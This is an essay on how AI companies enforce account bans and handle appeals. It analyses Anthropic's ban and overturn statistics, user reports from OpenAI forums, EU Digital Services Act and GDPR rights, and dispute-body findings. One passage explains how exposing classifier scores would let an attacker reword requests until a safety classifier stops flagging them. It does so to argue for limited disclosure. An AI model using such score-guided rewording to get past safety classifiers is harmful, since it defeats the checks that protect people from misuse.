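Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says that banned users can log in to appeal, export their data or delete their account without contacting anyone, though the company may restrict the export depending on the violation. Users who want to dispute a warning have to send an email. Anthropic gives no deadline for any of this and says that replies are taking longer than normal.

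### What users report

A developer's post in the OpenAI forum thread *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement* describes an appeal that was rejected without reasons. The developer had used Codex to build a tool for exporting account records from the company's own platform, and about a day later received an automated warning for cyber abuse. The developer appealed and was told only that the decision stood, not which request had triggered the warning or which rule it had broken. This is a single account, and OpenAI may have seen something that the post leaves out. But if the post is accurate, the developer still doesn't know what to avoid.

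It is also unclear how often a human decides an appeal. OpenAI stated in its EU transparency report for 2024 that a human agent reviews appeals over terminated accounts. A user in the thread *Caught in a False-Positive Wave?* reports a rejection within seconds and suspects no human was involved. One post can't show what usually happens, but OpenAI could remove the doubt by stating in every reply whether a person made the decision.

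Sometimes the operator already knows it has made mistakes. In *Account Deactivated*, rvarella asked for help with a rejected appeal. OpenAI's support staff confirmed that a fault had wrongly deactivated some accounts, but said that a review had left rvarella's account closed and that they could give no further information. Outsiders can't tell whether the fault caused this deactivation. "I don't have thousands of followers to make noise," rvarella wrote. An operator that discovers such a fault should find every affected account itself, so that users don't need persistence or publicity to get their accounts back.

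### Anthropic's bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic publishes figures for each half-year. It reported 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The overturn rate is the share of appeals that end with the decision reversed.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Appeals as a share of bans | Overturn rate | Overturned as a share of bans |
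|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Between the last two periods, bans and appeals each grew about eightfold, but reversals grew about 25-fold. Anthropic may have banned more people wrongly, perhaps because of one faulty detector. Its reviewers may also have become more lenient or better at spotting mistakes. The totals fit any of these explanations.

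Anthropic has also changed its description of what the figures cover. For the first half of 2025, Anthropic (2025) mentioned only violations of its Usage Policy, which sets out what people may do with its models. For the second half, Anthropic (2026) added its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. If the count changed with the wording, the early and late figures aren't comparable. The wording was the same in the last two periods, so it wouldn't explain the latest jump, although the mix of bans could still have shifted.

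### Why neither percentage is the wrongful ban rate

A critic could say that 10.6% of Anthropic's bans are wrong, and a defender could say that only 0.37% are. Neither figure measures that.

For every 1,000 people who lost accounts, only about 35 appealed, and they were not a random sample because they chose to appeal. Someone who knows she did nothing wrong has more reason to appeal than a spammer with 500 other accounts. But a spammer can file 500 appeals with a script, while an honest user who barely used the service may leave instead of appealing. The overturn rate could therefore be much higher or much lower than the error rate among all bans.

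Reviewers may also wrongly reject an honest person's appeal because the log looks bad, or believe a convincing lie. Some appeals from June were probably still undecided when the period ended. These would count as appeals but not yet as reversals, which lowers the overturn rate.

The table below shows two invented situations that both produce Anthropic's totals for the first half of 2026.

| | Few wrongful bans | Many wrongful bans |
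|---|---|---|
| Wrongful bans | 100,000 (0.9% of all bans) | 1,400,000 (12.3% of all bans) |
| Wrongly banned people who appeal | 50,000 (50%) | 70,000 (5%) |
| Their appeals that succeed | 42,000 (84%) | 42,000 (60%) |
| Unsuccessful appeals from rightly banned people | 348,000 | 328,000 |
| Total appeals | 398,000 | 398,000 |
| Wrongful bans never put right | 58,000 | 1,358,000 |

These situations would produce the same published figures, although one has 14 times as many wrongful bans as the other. If every reversal was correct, the figures show at least 42,000 wrongful bans.

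Many of the bans may have nothing to do with misuse, because Anthropic also bans accounts created from unsupported locations. Such a ban can be correct under the company's rules even if the person only wanted help with an essay, so an appeal will probably fail. The figures don't separate these people from those whom a misuse classifier flagged. They also leave out refusals and fallbacks that don't lead to a ban.

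Overturn rates at other companies vary so much that they can't all be error rates. For internal complaints under EU law in the second half of 2025, Maynard reports reversal rates ranging from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN. The reversal rate is at best an error rate for the decisions that people challenged, though Maynard calls it the closest thing the law provides to a "self-graded error rate". SHEIN's rate could be high because its sellers complain only when they have a strong case, or because the company restores almost anything on request.

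### Re-reviewing a random sample of bans

Anthropic could estimate the true rate of wrongful bans by having reviewers examine a random sample of bans, whether or not anyone appealed. Suppose they examine 1,000 of the 11.4 million bans and find that 30 were wrong. The estimated rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.1% to 4.3%, or roughly 240,000 to 485,000 accounts. If 3% is right, the 42,000 reversals corrected about one wrongful ban in eight. An auditor would learn far more about the appeals process from that share than from the overturn rate.

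A simple random sample might contain few ordinary customers. If spammers had opened 95% of the banned accounts in bulk, only about 50 of the 1,000 sampled accounts would belong to anyone else. Anthropic would do better to draw a separate sample for each ban reason, and another from accounts that had paid or been active for more than a month. With large enough samples, it could also compare results across languages and countries.

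The reviewers shouldn't know whether the owner appealed or how the appeal ended. Two people should judge each case separately, and neither should rely on the classifier that caused the ban. When the logs don't show whether a penetration test was authorized, the company could invite the owner to explain, and publish the share of cases that remain unclear.

The sample could also include rejected appeals. If new reviewers would have granted a tenth of them, the appeals process has its own problem with false positives.

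None of this would take much staff time. If two reviewers each spent 20 minutes on every case, 1,000 cases would take about 670 hours, or roughly four months' work for one person. A company that received 398,000 appeals in six months can spare that time.

### Rights under EU law

An operator must offer an appeal where the law gives people a right to one. Two EU laws may help, but neither covers every gate.

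| Provision | Who has to comply | What it gives the person | Main doubt for access gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | Services that store users' content | Specific reasons when the service restricts their content or account | Whether refusing one request to a chatbot counts |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | Online platforms, except small firms | A free internal complaint, which software alone can't decide | Whether a private chat is part of an online platform |
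| Digital Services Act, Article 21 | The same platforms | Review by a certified outside body | Whether any body will take the case, and whether the platform will follow its decision |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that process personal data under EU law | Protection against significant decisions made only by software | Whether losing access is significant enough |

Article 17 requires a service to tell the person which facts it relied on, which rule it applied, whether it used automated tools and how to challenge the decision. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform. According to the European Commission, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally since the law took effect.

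Few people take their complaint to an outside body. Maynard counts about 15,000 such disputes submitted in the second half of 2025, roughly one for every 3,000 internal complaints decided. These bodies usually charge users little or nothing, and platforms have to engage with them in good faith, but their decisions aren't binding, according to the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

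### What the outside bodies have found

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers its decisions on users' disputes with social media platforms from April 2025 to March 2026. About 88% of the 10,285 decisions went in the user's favour.

Most of those wins were default rulings, which aren't evidence that the platform was wrong. The Centre ruled for the user by default in 7,378 cases because the platform didn't supply the material. When the Centre could review the material, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. That figure covers both content wrongly taken down and harmful posts wrongly left up, which many users were complaining about. The overturn rate was 52% for removed posts and 35% for suspended accounts.

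The figure for suspensions comes from fewer than 150 cases, although the Centre had received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about them. The Centre asks for the last post that led to the suspension, but platforms usually can't or won't provide it. So suspended users, who had lost the most, were the least likely to get a real review. The Centre's decisions also took 65 days on average, which is too slow for someone who needs an account for work.

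Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that another body, User Rights, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of its concluded cases. Missing information again explains part of this. In cases about restricted content where the platform should have supplied information, 66% of decisions were based on missing information rather than a full review.

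Winning an appeal doesn't always change anything either. At User Rights, complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok but in fewer than 7% against Meta's platforms. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their three co-authors work for a company that sells moderation software, so all of them gain if platforms take the system more seriously. But the low figure for Meta is hard to dismiss, because it makes their own system look weak.

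### Which AI services the laws reach

The Digital Services Act was written mainly for social networks, online shops and search engines. Hajdari (2026) reported in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that ChatGPT had become the first AI chatbot classified as a search engine under the Act. The strictest duties start in January 2027. They include independent audits and an assessment of risks to fundamental rights, according to Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*.

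That status doesn't by itself give a blocked user a right to appeal, because Articles 20 and 21 apply to online platforms, not search engines. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) also points out that the legal position of the ordinary chat function is still unsettled.

In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores what users type, and partly a platform because it lets them share customised versions called GPTs. If they are right, someone who loses an account because of her prompts should get reasons under Article 17. The claim to a complaint and an outside review is strongest for a person whose public GPT OpenAI removes and weakest for a user whose private biology question goes unanswered.

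OpenAI already accepts some of these duties. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says that users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20. It covers services including ChatGPT, GPTs and the developer forum, but not the API or Codex, where OpenAI runs many of its cybersecurity and biology checks. Anthropic treats only some features of Claude.ai as covered by the Act. The Commission's list of outside bodies names no AI chatbot, though some bodies define their work by subject rather than platform and might accept a case about one.

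Other gates may fall outside these rights too. The Act doesn't treat a service as an online platform if sharing users' content is only a minor part of it, which will often exclude a newspaper's comment section. A face scan that keeps an adult out of a pornographic site doesn't remove any of that person's content, so Article 17 is a poor fit.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies to any type of service. As adopted, it gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

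One refused question would hardly be significant enough for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply. A ban that takes away a freelancer's main tool is much more likely to qualify, provided that no human was meaningfully involved in the decision. An age check is harder to classify, because an adult who fails a selfie check can often show a document instead. Article 22 protects people, not companies, so a firm can't use it even if its whole API account is cut off.

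### Whether giving reasons helps abusers

Companies often argue that explaining a block teaches people how to get around it. An interviewee in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) said companies "are afraid of the bad actors who game their systems". In the forum thread *False positives and third-party abuse in ChatGPT/Codex enforcement*, a user who worries about wrongful bans concedes that OpenAI can't publicly explain every signal it uses.

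The objection holds for some details. An attacker who sees that a request scored 0.91 and a reworded version scored 0.84 knows that the rewording helped and can keep going until the score falls below the threshold. If a company tells a spammer that it linked his accounts through a shared payment card, he will use different cards. In biology, pointing to the dangerous step in a protocol could itself help someone planning harm.

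It is much weaker for the basic facts, which are the request that was blocked and the rule applied. An attacker already knows that his request failed and can usually guess that it was because he asked about malware, so he learns little from being told. The honest developer with the export tool had no idea that it looked like abuse, and she would have learned a great deal from those two facts.

This suggests giving different people different amounts of detail. The post about the export tool asks for the request that triggered the warning, the section of the policy and a short description of the problem. Every user could get that much, except where naming the problem would be dangerous. Users who have verified their identity and purpose could also see the passage that caused concern. Only the reviewer and any outside body that hears the case would get the full record, including scores and links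 between accounts.

People who lose an account after several small violations need to see all of them. In *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, agreed with Meta's ban on an account that had threatened a journalist but had concerns about how Meta bans people in general. According to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*, the Board wants a dashboard where users can see their violations, the role AI played and how to appeal. This is only a suggestion, because the Board made no formal recommendations in the case, according to Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*.

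A reason also has to be true. A language model can write a convincing explanation of a classifier's decision that has little to do with what caused the score. It is safer for the operator to identify the request and the rule, and to admit when it doesn't know which words set off the classifier.

Reserving the most sensitive details for an outside reviewer works only if the operator hands them over. Appeals Centre Europe could review so few suspensions because platforms didn't share those details, and its default rulings in favour of users weren't binding. If a default ruling restored the account, with exceptions for serious threats, operators would have a much stronger reason to send the record.
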